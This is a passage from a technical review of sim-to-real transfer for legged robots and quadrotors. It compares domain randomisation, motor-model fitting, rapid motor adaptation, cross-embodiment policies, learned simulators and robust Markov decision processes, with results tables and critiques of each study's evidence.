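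Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, went further and dropped the randomisation altogether, training policies for the four-legged Laikago robot in a simulator with fixed parameters. Without further training, the policies made the real robot trot (swinging diagonally opposite legs together) and pace (swinging the two legs on one side together). This was unexpected because Peng, the first author of the puck-pushing work, had reported with others that direct transfer failed for similar movements on the same model of robot.

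The researchers measured the largest change each policy could withstand for ten seconds without losing its balance. The trotting policy coped with 9 kg of extra mass and a 17 ms delay in simulation, and with 10 kg and 16 ms on the real robot. The pacing policy transferred less well, coping with 20 kg in simulation but only 8 kg on the robot. Both gaits could climb slopes of at least 11 degrees in simulation but only 4 degrees in reality. To protect the hardware, the team tested only one policy per gait on the robot.

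Xie and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier work to two design choices. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, and their joint controller was soft, with a stiffness of 40 N m/rad compared with 220 in the earlier work. They then reversed each choice in turn. The stiff version used 160 N m/rad because higher values could make the robot unstable. The randomised versions varied mass by 20%, inertia by 50%, stiffness by ±20 N m/rad, and delay from 0 to 20 ms.

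| Policy | Randomised dynamics | Extra mass (simulation) | Delay (simulation) | Sideways push (simulation) | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, standard design | no | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | success |
| Pace, no velocity estimate | no | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | failure |
| Pace, no velocity estimate | yes | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | failure |
| Trot, standard design | no | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | success |
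| Trot, stiff joints | no | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | failure |
| Trot, stiff joints | yes | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | failure |

Each simulated limit is an average over three policies, and some are imprecise, such as the 18 kg for the stiff trot, which has a standard deviation of 12 kg. But randomisation did not make either altered design work on the robot. It greatly raised the tolerance for delay but lowered the tolerance for extra mass, even though mass was one of the randomised quantities. The extra tolerance for delay helped little because the real robot's delay was under 4 ms.

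Without a velocity estimate, the robot could not control its sideways drift and often fell sideways, even when training included sideways pushes. With stiff joints, the legs followed their target angles closely, and a foot sometimes kicked backwards when, by the policy's timing, it should already have been on the ground, whereas with soft joints the legs lagged well behind their targets. Xie and colleagues suggest that a soft policy uses the target angle to command a certain force, which makes the timing of contact less critical. Later researchers tested the effect of gains in controlled experiments.

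The table does not include the standard design with randomisation, so we can't tell from it whether randomisation would have made a good design more robust. The researchers did train such a policy for trotting, but they report only its top speed, which was 0.9 m/s against 1.1 m/s without randomisation, both in simulation and on the robot. In another test they randomised only the delay, up to 20 ms, and the delay the policy could tolerate rose from 17 to 32 ms, again in both settings. They conclude that engineers should randomise only the parameters that cause trouble.

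The Laikago policies trained without randomisation were still trained under some disturbance, though not under changed physics. As in most reinforcement learning, the training added random noise to the policy's actions. The noise on each joint target had a standard deviation of about 0.08 radians, which corresponds to roughly 3 N m of torque at a stiffness of 40 N m/rad.

### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

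If the randomised range is too narrow to include the real robot, success depends on how much mismatch the policy happens to tolerate. Examples are the Minitaur controller trained at a single inertia and the Laikago policy that failed once the delay exceeded 17 ms. The range can also exclude the real robot because the simulator lacks the relevant parameter. Varying masses and friction will not prepare a policy for delay if every command in the simulator takes effect immediately.

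Too wide a range can instead make the policy needlessly cautious. Suppose that reward is simply distance covered, and that a fast gait moves at 1.1 m/s but falls at once in some of the training settings, while a cautious gait moves at 0.9 m/s and never falls. The cautious gait earns more reward on average if the fast one falls in more than about 18% of the settings. Training then favours the cautious gait, even if the real robot would never meet the settings that make the fast one fall. A policy that could identify its current setting would not have to make this compromise, which is the idea behind rapid motor adaptation.

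The measured speeds of the Laikago policies and the lower peak of the randomised Minitaur controller both fit this account. However, each experiment compared only one set of ranges with no randomisation, so the results show that randomisation can make a policy slower, but not how wide the ranges must be before this happens.

### What each side can claim

The best argument for modelling the motors is that randomisation fails when the simulator has the wrong structure. Controllers trained with a bad motor model failed on the Minitaur despite random pushes during training, and on ANYmal despite randomised bodies. A more accurate model also avoids training the policy to handle robots that don't exist, so it need not make the robot slower.

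The main argument for randomisation is that a robot's dynamics change. Minitaur's battery voltage falls from 16.8 to 14 V as the battery drains, its motors weaken with wear, and its delay varies from moment to moment because its computer doesn't run on a strict schedule. A simulator calibrated perfectly to the robot at one moment would give the policy no practice with these changes. Randomisation also needs no torque sensors, which many robots lack.

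These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Xie and colleagues accept that ANYmal needed a better motor model and that Minitaur needed randomised delay. On the evidence from the three robots, it makes sense to correct known errors in the simulator first and to randomise what remains uncertain or changes during use. This doesn't settle how to choose the variation when nobody knows what the simulator is missing, and newer projects have tried several approaches.

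### Training in several simulators at once

Changing a simulator's parameters does not change its basic method of computing contacts and motion. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained one policy in several physics engines at once. A simulated Unitree G1 humanoid had to imitate 14 recorded human movements, and an attempt failed if the average position error across the body ever exceeded half a metre. The researchers then ran the policies, unchanged, in MuJoCo, an engine that had not been used to train any of them.

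| Training engines | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|
| IsaacSim | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 12.1% |
| IsaacGym | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 10.0% |
| IsaacSim, IsaacGym and Genesis | 56.4% |

Lei and colleagues highlight a gain of 52.8 percentage points over training in IsaacSim alone, but the gain over training in IsaacGym alone is 6.4 points. Training in several engines is still useful if a developer can't tell in advance which engine is closest to the target. Adding engines did not always help, however. Training in IsaacSim and Genesis together gave slightly worse results in MuJoCo than training in Genesis alone. When IsaacGym was the unfamiliar engine, the same pair reached 40% together, compared with 14.3% and 4.3% separately.

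The policies in this table were trained without parameter randomisation, and the direct comparison with randomisation covers a single movement. On that movement, policies trained with randomised parameters in either IsaacGym or IsaacSim succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo, while the policy trained in all three engines succeeded every time. However, the policy trained in both IsaacGym and IsaacSim also succeeded in only 10% of attempts, so training in two engines was no better than randomising the parameters of one.

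Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that a mixture of engines has a smaller gap to reality than any single engine. The proof assumes that real physics lies closer to some weighted blend of the engines than to any one of them, and it uses the best possible weights, which nobody knows in practice. It also blends the engines' predictions at every step, whereas in training each copy of the robot stays in one engine. The proof therefore explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee it. They also ran policies successfully on a real G1, this time adding parameter randomisation, but they give no success rates and no comparison with a policy trained in a single engine.

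### Random torques in place of random parameters

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, start from the observation that a wrong parameter has the same effect as an extra torque. Take a single joint with inertia M in the simulator and M + ΔM in reality. The real joint obeys

(M + ΔM) q̈ = τ, which rearranges to M q̈ = τ − ΔM q̈

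where q̈ is the joint's acceleration. The simulated joint would therefore move like the real one if the simulator added a torque of −ΔM q̈. The same rearrangement works for errors in friction, gravity, contact and the motors. Ordinary randomisation can produce only the extra torques that the simulator's own formulas allow.

To get more variety, the researchers compute the extra torque with a small neural network that takes the simulated robot's state as input. They never train this network, but draw new random weights for it at the start of each episode, so each episode has its own consistent but unfamiliar physics. The extra torque can reach 50 N m at each joint, and the forces on the body can reach 80 N. Half of the simulated robots train without disturbance so that the policy still learns a proper gait.

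Cha and colleagues used TOCABI, a humanoid 180 cm tall that weighs about 100 kg, to compare their method with ordinary domain randomisation and with random force injection, which adds random forces that don't depend on the robot's state. In one test, they added springs that pulled each simulated joint back towards its starting angle. None of the policies had trained with such springs. The table gives the average forward speed when the commanded speed was 0.8 m/s.

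| Simulated joints | Domain randomisation | Random force injection | State-dependent torques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| Damping and friction at the top of the randomised range | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| Springs added | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

The springs are a clear example of a parameter missing from the randomisation. The new method did best, although it lost more than half of its speed. The domain-randomised policy was already slow with normal joints, averaging 0.42 m/s, which implies an error of at least 0.38 m/s. In a separate test under normal conditions, at the same commanded speed, its typical error was only 0.20 m/s. These two results are inconsistent, so the policy's slowness may reflect a baseline in the table that is weaker than it should be, rather than excessive caution.

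A second test is fairer to domain randomisation because it used the same parameter ranges as that policy's training. Across 2,048 simulated robots walking for 20 seconds, the success rates were 94.1% for domain randomisation, 82.3% for random force injection and 99.7% for state-dependent torques. When the researchers widened the ranges by 10% and also varied the ground friction, the rates fell to 89.5%, 77.9% and 98.4%. The policy trained with state-dependent torques did best in both cases, although its training had included randomised delay but none of the other randomised parameters.

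On the real robot, the three methods performed about equally well on the laboratory floor, though domain randomisation was the most accurate at turning. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, every domain-randomised policy fell, random force injection had mixed results, and every policy trained with state-dependent torques crossed the mat. The comparison covered only a few policies per method, but the results support the argument that broader variation helps when the real conditions include something the simulator leaves out.

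### Fitting the motor from its movements

The actuator network for ANYmal needed torque measurements, which many cheaper robots can't provide. In *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2025) fit a motor model using only the commands and the recorded movement. Their simulator is differentiable, meaning it can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect its prediction error.

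The researchers removed a motor from a two-legged robot called miniPi, clamped it to a table and had it swing a rod of known mass. They cut the recordings into segments of four one-millisecond steps. For each segment, the simulator started from the measured state and predicted the movement, and the algorithm then adjusted the motor's friction, damping and armature to reduce the error. (Armature is the extra inertia that the motor's spinning parts add to the joint.)

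To check the result, they ran an existing walking policy on the real robot and in two simulators. The simulated robot's final displacement differed from the real one's by 0.16 m with the fitted motor and by 1.13 m with the default motor, where the simulated robot fell over. They then trained a new policy in each simulator and ran both on the real miniPi ten times, for seven seconds each. With the policy from the default simulator, the robot travelled 1.12 m in the commanded direction and turned 109 degrees off course. With the policy from the fitted simulator, it travelled 1.64 m and turned 27 degrees off course.

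*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same walking figures, so the two papers describe one walking experiment. The later paper's new evidence is about a single geared motor from another robot, the ROKI-2. The baseline, a neural network trained on torque measurements from a test stand, mostly at steady speeds, predicted the joint's position with an average error of 14.20 milliradians. A neural network fitted to recorded movements reduced the error to 7.54 milliradians, and a model with just three fitted parameters reduced it to 8.73.

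The gain came mainly from fitting the model to movement. A simpler search method that doesn't need a differentiable simulator found an equally good three-parameter model in about the same time. A third approach learned a correction to the commands instead of a motor model. It reached 7.17 milliradians but took 46 minutes to train, compared with 2 minutes for the neural motor model.

The walking experiment is good evidence for fitting the motor model rather than using its default settings. It doesn't show that fitting works better than randomisation, because neither policy was trained with randomisation. Kovalev and colleagues criticise randomisation because its ranges can exclude the real robot's dynamics or make a policy too cautious. A third miniPi policy, trained with the default motor model and sensible randomisation, would have tested that criticism directly.

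Other projects combine the two approaches. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a policy for the four-legged Unitree Go1 with an actuator network like ANYmal's and with randomised friction, link masses and centre of mass. The robot reached 2.0 m/s and recovered from three increasingly hard kicks. They mention significant problems with transfer before they added the actuator network, but give no figures for how much it helped.

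## Policies that infer their own body while running

A policy trained under many different dynamics has to be cautious only if it can't tell which dynamics it currently faces. The robot's movements usually give clues. If the policy requests the same joint angles as before but the legs lag further behind them, the robot has probably picked up a load or its motors have weakened. If the feet meet unusually little resistance, the ground is probably slippery. A network that receives the recent commands and the resulting movements can therefore estimate the dynamics while the robot is operating.

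The robot hand's memory came to do something like this as a side effect of training. Other researchers have designed policies for walking and flying robots around such an estimate, first to handle changes in load and friction and later to handle entirely different bodies.

### Rapid motor adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (*RMA*, 2021) introduced rapid motor adaptation on the A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg. They trained two networks in simulation, one after the other.

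In the first phase, the simulator supplies 17 numbers that describe the current conditions: the mass and position of the load, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the terrain. An encoder μ compresses this list, e, into a code z of eight numbers. The base policy π then chooses target joint angles a from the robot's state x, its previous action and the code:

z = μ(e)

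a = π(x, a_previous, z)

Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the base policy together, so the code comes to contain whatever helps the policy choose good actions.

A real robot has no access to e, so in the second phase an adaptation module learns to predict z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. The simulator can compute the true z, so this is ordinary supervised learning that minimises the squared difference between the predicted and true values. During this phase, the simulated robot walks using the module's predictions, even though they are poor at first. If it used the true z instead, the module would train only on smooth walking and never on the stumbles that its own errors cause.

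The code is easier to predict than the 17 numbers because different conditions can affect the robot's motion in the same way, as they did for the loaded joint. If those conditions also require the same action, the code doesn't need to distinguish between them.

Kumar and colleagues compared the method with several alternatives in simulation, training three policies per method and running 1,000 episodes for each. The test ranges were slightly wider than in training, with loads of up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg, and conditions changed about once a second on average.

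| Method | Information about the dynamics | Success | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | true code from the simulator | 76.2% | 1.35 m |
| Rapid motor adaptation | code predicted from recent motion | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Domain randomisation | none | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Online system identification | prediction of the parameters themselves | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| Base policy without the adaptation module | no prediction | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
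| Code optimised from trial runs | code fitted to 40,000 steps of experience | 41.7% | 0.95 m |

The 11-point gain over domain randomisation is the best measure here of what the inference adds. Predicting the code instead of reading it from the simulator lowered the success rate by only 2.7 points. The expert, which reads the code, also failed in almost a quarter of its episodes, so most of the remaining failures had little to do with the estimate. The last method was at a disadvantage because conditions that change every second leave little time to collect trial data.

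The simulator also varied the controller's gains, but only slightly, with a stiffness of 50 to 60 in training and 45 to 65 in testing. The gains were not among the 17 numbers, so even the expert received no direct information about them. These results therefore provide little evidence of how well the method would work with a very different controller.

On the real A1, the researchers compared rapid motor adaptation with the manufacturer's controller and with the base policy alone. They ran five trials per task, but reduced this to two when a method failed badly, to protect the hardware. With the adaptation module, the robot crossed a memory-foam mattress and uneven foam every time, and managed a 15 cm step down in 80% of trials. The manufacturer's controller failed on the uneven foam and began to struggle with an 8 kg load, while the adaptive policy carried 12 kg with a high success rate.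 The base policy alone could walk on a wooden floor, but with loads above 8 kg it mostly stood still.

These real-robot trials show that the adaptation module matters, but not how much it improves on domain randomisation. The base policy had learned to rely on an informative code, so removing it is a harsher test than training a policy without one from the start. Outdoors, the robot walked through sand, mud and tall grass without failing. It succeeded in 70% of trials on the stairs of a hiking trail and in 80% on piles of cement and pebbles. The researchers tested no other method outdoors.

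They also recorded the predicted code during individual runs. When they threw a 5 kg load onto the robot's back, parts of the code jumped and stayed at their new values. The knee torque settled at a higher level, and the gait returned roughly to its earlier rhythm. The code changed similarly when the robot, with its feet wrapped in plastic, stepped onto oiled plastic. It completed this crossing in 90% of runs.

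### One policy for many quadrotors

Rapid motor adaptation dealt with one robot under changing conditions. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a single policy to fly many different quadrotors, drones with four propellers. Engineers often have to retune a quadrotor's controllers after changing even a battery or propeller. The RAPTOR policy sends commands directly to the four motors, so it has no low-level controller to compensate for such differences.

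The researchers first needed a wide but realistic range of training quadrotors. If they had drawn mass, size and motor power independently, many of the machines would have been physically absurd. Instead they drew a few basic quantities and calculated the rest:

- The ratio of maximum thrust to weight lies between 1.5 and 5. Together with the mass, it fixes the motors' total thrust.
- The mass lies between 20 g and 5 kg. The simulator draws its cube root evenly, because mass grows roughly with the cube of size. Drawing mass evenly would have put fewer than 2% of the quadrotors below 100 g, while this scheme puts about 13% there.
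- The length of the arms follows from the mass, with some random variation in proportions.
- The ratio of turning force to rotational inertia lies between 40 and 1,200, which determines how sharply the quadrotor can tilt.
- The time constants for the motors to respond are 0.03 to 0.1 seconds when speeding up and 0.03 to 0.3 seconds when slowing down.

Training then had two stages:

1. The researchers sampled 1,000 quadrotors and trained a separate teacher policy for each with reinforcement learning. A teacher flies only one quadrotor, so it has nothing to infer. It also receives the true motor speeds and any outside force on the quadrotor, which the student does not.
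2. A single student policy flies all 1,000 simulated quadrotors. At each step, the teacher for that quadrotor computes the motor commands it would have sent in the same situation, and the student adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference from its own commands.

The student receives no label for the quadrotor it is flying. Two teachers may give different commands at the same position and speed, so the student can match both only by using the history of the flight. For example, if that history shows that a motor command of 1 produces an acceleration of 1 and a command of 2 produces an acceleration of 4, each one step later, the student could infer both the delay and the curve that relates command to thrust.

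Eschmann and colleagues had first tried to train one recurrent policy on all the quadrotors directly with reinforcement learning, but saw no sign that it would converge. By contrast, all 1,000 teachers learned to fly well, and each took 31 minutes to train on one processor core. Training all the teachers took about 34 hours on a laptop, and training the student took another 1.9 hours.

The student has only 2,084 parameters. Its input layer turns 22 numbers (position, orientation, speeds and the last four motor commands) into 16. A gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM in the robot hand, combines these with a memory of another 16 numbers, and an output layer produces four motor commands. The three layers have 368, 1,648 and 68 parameters. The policy uses less than 10% of the computing power available on even the smallest quadrotor tested.

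### Ten real quadrotors

The researchers ran the student on ten real quadrotors without retraining. The machines differed in propellers, motors and control software, and one had a flexible frame, although every simulated frame was rigid. They weighed from 32 g to 2.4 kg, but the heaviest was a quadrotor of about 1.2 kg carrying 1.2 kg of water bottles. It only hovered with that load, but could also follow a path with half of it.

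In the main test, the quadrotors flew a figure of eight five times in a row. With 10-second loops, the typical distance from the intended path averaged 0.11 m across the machines (range 0.07 to 0.19 m). With 5.5-second loops, it averaged 0.20 m (range 0.17 to 0.29 m).

The same team had earlier trained a policy specifically for the Crazyflie, a 35 g quadrotor. On the faster loop, the general policy's error was 0.19 m, compared with 0.17 m for the specialised one. Counting only horizontal error, the figures were 0.19 m and 0.15 m. Two other neural-network policies had errors of 0.23 m and 0.25 m on the same path. The general policy was therefore somewhat less accurate than the specialised one on this machine, but we don't know whether the difference would be similar on the others.

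The disturbance tests were demonstrations, without success rates. In one, a blow from below tilted a quadrotor by more than 90 degrees, and it lost height but recovered. In another, the researchers replaced one, two and then three of a quadrotor's two-bladed propellers with three-bladed ones. It still followed paths in every case, although every quadrotor in training had four identical propellers. Outdoors, one quadrotor flew at up to 10 m/s in wind of about 7 m/s. The policy was also started with an empty memory on a quadrotor already moving at 4.5 m/s, and brought it under control.

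The student trained on five-second flights but flew real quadrotors for several minutes, until the battery ran out. This matters because small errors in the policy's memory could have built up over the longer flights.

### What the quadrotor policy's memory contains

To find out what the 16 memory values encoded, Eschmann and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts the thrust-to-weight ratio from them. They used 100 new simulated flights for each of the 1,000 training quadrotors and held back 20% of the data for testing. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the ratio. Its typical error was about 0.22, on a scale from 1.5 to 5, and its predictions improved during a flight.

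This result is much more precise than the robot hand's prediction of whether a cube was larger or smaller than average. Like that prediction, it doesn't show that the policy uses the information. The test used new flights of the same quadrotors, so it also doesn't show how accurately the memory would encode the ratio for an unfamiliar machine.

The flight tests give some indirect evidence. When the researchers rested a tool on top of a flying quadrotor, it adjusted to the extra weight and did not settle at a lower height. But the policy also receives its previous motor commands, so even a network without memory could in principle keep raising the command until the height error disappeared, much as shifting the target corrected the loaded joint. Recovering the right height therefore doesn't prove that the policy had inferred the weight.

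Another clue is that some of the quadrotors bobbed slowly up and down, which the researchers reproduced in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They suggest that the policy estimates thrust by comparing changes in velocity with its recent commands, so late readings would throw off the estimate. That is plausible, but a delay can make almost any feedback controller oscillate. A more direct test would have been to erase the policy's memory in mid-flight, as in the robot-hand experiments, or to train a student without memory on the same 1,000 teachers.

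### Walking with an unfamiliar body

All quadrotors have four motors, so one network can control them without changing its inputs and outputs. Legged robots differ in the number of legs and joints as well as in mass and strength, so a policy that works on many of them needs a common format for its commands.

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) solve this with a fixed list of joint positions long enough to cover most current legged robots. The policy outputs a target for every joint on the list, and each robot uses only the entries for its own joints. They trained the policy in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The generator varied the joints and their order, the masses, the controller gains and the joint limits. It followed common design principles but did not copy the exact parameters of any robot on the market.

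The policy receives no description of its body and has to infer it from experience. Its network is a transformer, the type used in language models, which can use information from many earlier steps. It stores its results from each stretch of time for use in the next. With six layers and stretches of 128 steps, its memory covers up to 896 steps, or about 18 seconds, compared with half a second in rapid motor adaptation.

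The policy also keeps its memory after a fall. In training, the robot can fall and start again for a random amount of time, then makes a final attempt. The reward covers all attempts, so a policy can gain from an early fall if it walks better afterwards.

Liu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on ten commercial and research robots not seen in training, with 1,000 trials per robot on rough ground. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how far the robot moved towards a random goal. TRON1 is a two-legged robot without ankle joints, which makes balancing especially hard.

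| Policy | Average over ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, from the first step | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Transformer told the body's geometry, with a short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Gated recurrent unit, trained like LocoFormer | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Separate policy trained on each robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

LocoFormer came close to the specialised policies without having seen any of the ten robots. It's less clear why it beat the other general policies. Unlike LocoFormer, the transformer in the third row receives the body's geometry and can look back over only 64 steps. A version of LocoFormer with the same short memory and no geometry input would have shown how much the longer memory contributes.

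The recurrent network's poor result is surprising because a gated recurrent unit with 16 values was enough in RAPTOR, although both the tasks and the training differ greatly. Eschmann and colleagues also failed to train a recurrent policy directly with reinforcement learning, and succeeded only after switching to teachers. The recurrent network's low score may therefore reflect difficulty in training rather than too small a memory.

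In tests on real robots, Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a walking Go2, a four-legged robot made by Unitree. It tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked on the other three legs after 2 to 3 seconds. When they switched off the wheels of a wheeled version, it changed from rolling to walking. A two-legged configuration with no ankle motors fell on its first attempt but walked steadily on its third. A robot with its lower legs removed stepped in place before it began to move forward with large swings of its thighs. The paper gives the time it spent stepping in place as 7 to 8 seconds in one passage and tens of seconds in another.

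None of these tests has a success rate, so they show what the policy can do but not how reliably. No robot in training had three legs, and the stilts in another test lengthened the legs well beyond the training range. Training this broader policy took about 500 times as much computing as training a policy for one robot.

### How many bodies are enough?

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) measures how performance on new bodies depends on the number of bodies in training. The researchers generated 1,012 robots: 348 humanoids, 332 with four legs and 332 with six. The robots differed in the size of their parts, the number of knee joints per leg and the range of each joint. They kept about 20% of the robots for testing. As with RAPTOR, they trained a separate expert for each remaining robot, then one policy to copy all the experts.

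This policy does not infer its body. It receives a description of every joint, drawn from the robot's design file, and uses these descriptions to handle any number of joints. In simplified form, with d_j for the description of joint j and o_j for its current readings, the network first computes

s = Σ_j w(d_j) · f(o_j)

Here f turns the readings into a list of features, and w uses the description to set how much each feature counts. The sum s has the same length for a robot with 12 joints as for one with 20. The network combines s with readings from the robot's body, then runs its final stage once for each joint, using that joint's description to produce the joint's command. Unlike a fixed list of joints, this method has no built-in maximum number of joints.

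The policy earned an average reward of about 18 on the unseen test robots when trained on 5% of the available robots, the smallest training set, and almost 30 when trained on all 817 training robots. For robots with four or six legs, the benefit of adding training robots levelled off after about 100, while humanoids kept improving throughout. The researchers also collected more data from the same 5% of robots, but performance stopped improving after about four times as much data, so the gain came from the variety of bodies and not just from more practice.

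The type of body also mattered. Policies trained on only humanoids, only four-legged robots or only six-legged ones earned between a fifth and a half of the best mixed policy's reward on the mixed test set. Within each type, the generated robots all had the same joint damping, motor type and distribution of mass, so the results don't show how many examples a policy needs to cope with changes in those properties.

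The final policy controlled a real Go2 and a real H1 humanoid without further training, although it worked less well on the H1. When the researchers restricted one knee of the Go2, the robot adopted a stable limp. They give no success rates for these tests.

A design file can provide a policy with a description of its body before the first step, while a policy like LocoFormer may fall before it has gathered enough experience to infer its body. But the file will not include a motor that fails during a walk or a load added later. A policy could start with the file's description and correct it using recent motion.

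### Outside the training range

A policy that infers its dynamics can fail outside its training range in two ways. It may estimate the dynamics wrongly because it has never had to interpret the movements they produce, or it may estimate them well but have learned no suitable action for them.

Policies vary widely in how far they can go beyond their training range. The A1 carried 12 kg after training with loads of up to 6 kg. Eschmann and colleagues trained their policy on thrust-to-weight ratios of up to 5, then tested it on a simulated quadrotor with a ratio of about 12. It flew stably and could follow fast paths, but with a large error in height. When the researchers limited the quadrotor's ratio to 5, the tracking became excellent, which suggests that the unfamiliar ratio had caused the error. When LocoFormer's researchers doubled the ranges of the physical parameters, its simulated robots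 stayed upright longer if they had more practice time.

In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a small amount of real data to adapt a policy to one condition outside its training range. They trained the original policy for a TRON1 robot, which weighs about 19 kg, with loads from −1 to 3 kg, where a negative load means a lighter body. They then loaded the robot with 15 kg, about 80% of its own weight, and in a separate test had it walk on oiled plastic.

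Their method has four steps:

1. While the policy trains in the simulator, a second network learns to predict the robot's next state from its recent states and actions. The researchers also save 320 versions of the policy from different points in its training.
2. They run 20 of these versions on the real robot under the new condition and collect about 30 minutes of data.
3. They use the data to retrain the prediction network, which then serves as a simulator for that condition.
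4. They continue training the policy inside this learned simulator. Several copies of the network's final layers make each prediction, and the policy loses reward where they disagree, since disagreement suggests that the prediction is unreliable.

Because the policy's weights change, this is no longer a fixed-policy test.

The variety of the data mattered. A prediction network trained on data from a single good policy could predict steady walking for a policy that fell at once. In a simulated experiment with a fixed total of 40,000 recorded steps, the score after retraining was 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with data from 50, and 0.90 with data from 320. Prediction errors also build up over time, so the researchers limited each imagined run to two seconds. With 20-second runs, success on the slippery floor dropped from 93.6% to 12.6%.

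They compared several methods in MuJoCo, which they had not used for the initial training. The table shows the average success rates over three training runs.

| Method | 15 kg load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, narrow training range | 3.3% | 53.7% |
| Domain randomisation with a wide range | 0% | 0% |
| Rapid motor adaptation with the same wide range | 70.0% | 94.7% |
| Simulator refitted to the data, then a new policy | 96.0% | 0% |
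| Learned simulator | 97.3% | 98.7% |

Domain randomisation scored zero with the wide range, which included loads of up to 20 kg, because the robot stayed up by walking on its knees. Dai and colleagues wanted upright walking, so they counted this as a failure. The wide range clearly made the policy too cautious, a problem that rapid motor adaptation largely avoided with the same range. The refitted simulator scored zero on the slippery floor because the fitting procedure estimated the friction at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25. With the heavy load, where the fit was better, it did almost as well as the learned simulator.

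Both test conditions lay inside the training range for rapid motor adaptation, so the comparison shows that including a condition in training doesn't guarantee good performance there. It doesn't show how the method performs outside that range. With the heavy load, the method's success rate also varied greatly between training runs (standard deviation of 26 percentage points).

On the real robot, the original policy failed all five trials with the load and all five on the oiled surface. After adaptation, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on the oil. The researchers did not run the other methods on the real robot, so the evidence of an advantage over them comes only from simulation.

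Collecting the data is the main practical difficulty. Kumar and colleagues had argued that even three to five minutes of walking data might be impractical to collect in a new environment, because a robot that has not yet adapted would fall and damage itself. Dai and colleagues needed about 30 minutes for each condition, and their original policy failed every test trial in those conditions. They chose policies they expected to remain controllable, and name safer data collection as a goal for future work.

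## Training against the worst case

Domain randomisation maximises a policy's average performance, which can hide near-certain failure in one condition. The worst-case objective instead judges a policy by the condition in which it does worst:

maximise min J(π, ξ) over π, where the minimum runs over all ξ in U

Here U is the uncertainty set, the collection of dynamics that the designer wants the policy to handle. Each setting of the dynamics is either in the set or not, with no probability attached.

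Suppose two policies push a box across floors with high, medium or low friction, with these invented success rates:

| Policy | High friction | Medium friction | Low friction | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 95% | 30% | 75% | 30% |
| B | 75% | 70% | 65% | 70% | 65% |

Policy A has the higher average score, but B has the higher worst-case score. The means in the table give each floor equal weight. If only one floor in a hundred had low friction, A would succeed 97% of the time and B 72%, and A's average stays higher until low friction makes up about 42% of the floors. These proportions don't affect the worst-case scores, but the choice of floors in the set matters a great deal. Without the low-friction floor, A has the higher worst-case score, 95% to 70%. If the designer adds an icy floor on which both policies always fail, both score zero and the worst-case objective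 gives no basis for choosing between them.

A compromise is conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst share of outcomes. Over each policy's worst two floors, policy A averages 62.5% and policy B averages 67.5%.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Planning for the worst case has its own branch of theory, the robust Markov decision process, in which a set of transition rules replaces the single rule. Its central equation defines the value V(s) of a state, the best return that the agent can guarantee from there:

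V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in P(s, a) of E[V(s′)] }

In state s, the agent picks an action a and receives the reward r(s, a). An imaginary opponent, called nature, then picks the probabilities p of the next state s′ from a set P(s, a), choosing those that leave the agent worst off. If each set contains only one p, this reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation.

The equation assumes rectangularity, which means that the uncertain dynamics at each state and action can vary independently of those at every other. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) explains that this lets a computer handle the uncertainty one state and action at a time. The computer starts with any guess for V, applies the right-hand side of the equation to every state, and repeats with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error in V by at most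 γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce it to under 1% of its original size.

The problem is NP-hard for unrestricted sets, even convex ones, according to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), non-rectangular sets also lack the property that shrinks the error, so the repeated calculation no longer works.

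Rectangularity also makes the policy cautious, because it lets nature combine dynamics that could never occur together. Suppose a robot must slide a box across a floor and stop it at a line. Sliding works 90% of the time at low friction and 50% at high friction, while stopping works 50% of the time at low friction and 90% at high friction. A real floor has the same friction throughout, so the robot succeeds in 45% of attempts on either floor. Under rectangularity, nature can make the floor rough while the box should slide and slippery while it should stop, which lowers the calculated guarantee to 25%. The guarantee is still valid, because nature could also keep the friction constant, but it is lower than necessary. If the robot could also carry the box and succeed 40% of the time on any floor, the robust policy would be to carry it, although sliding is better on both real floors.

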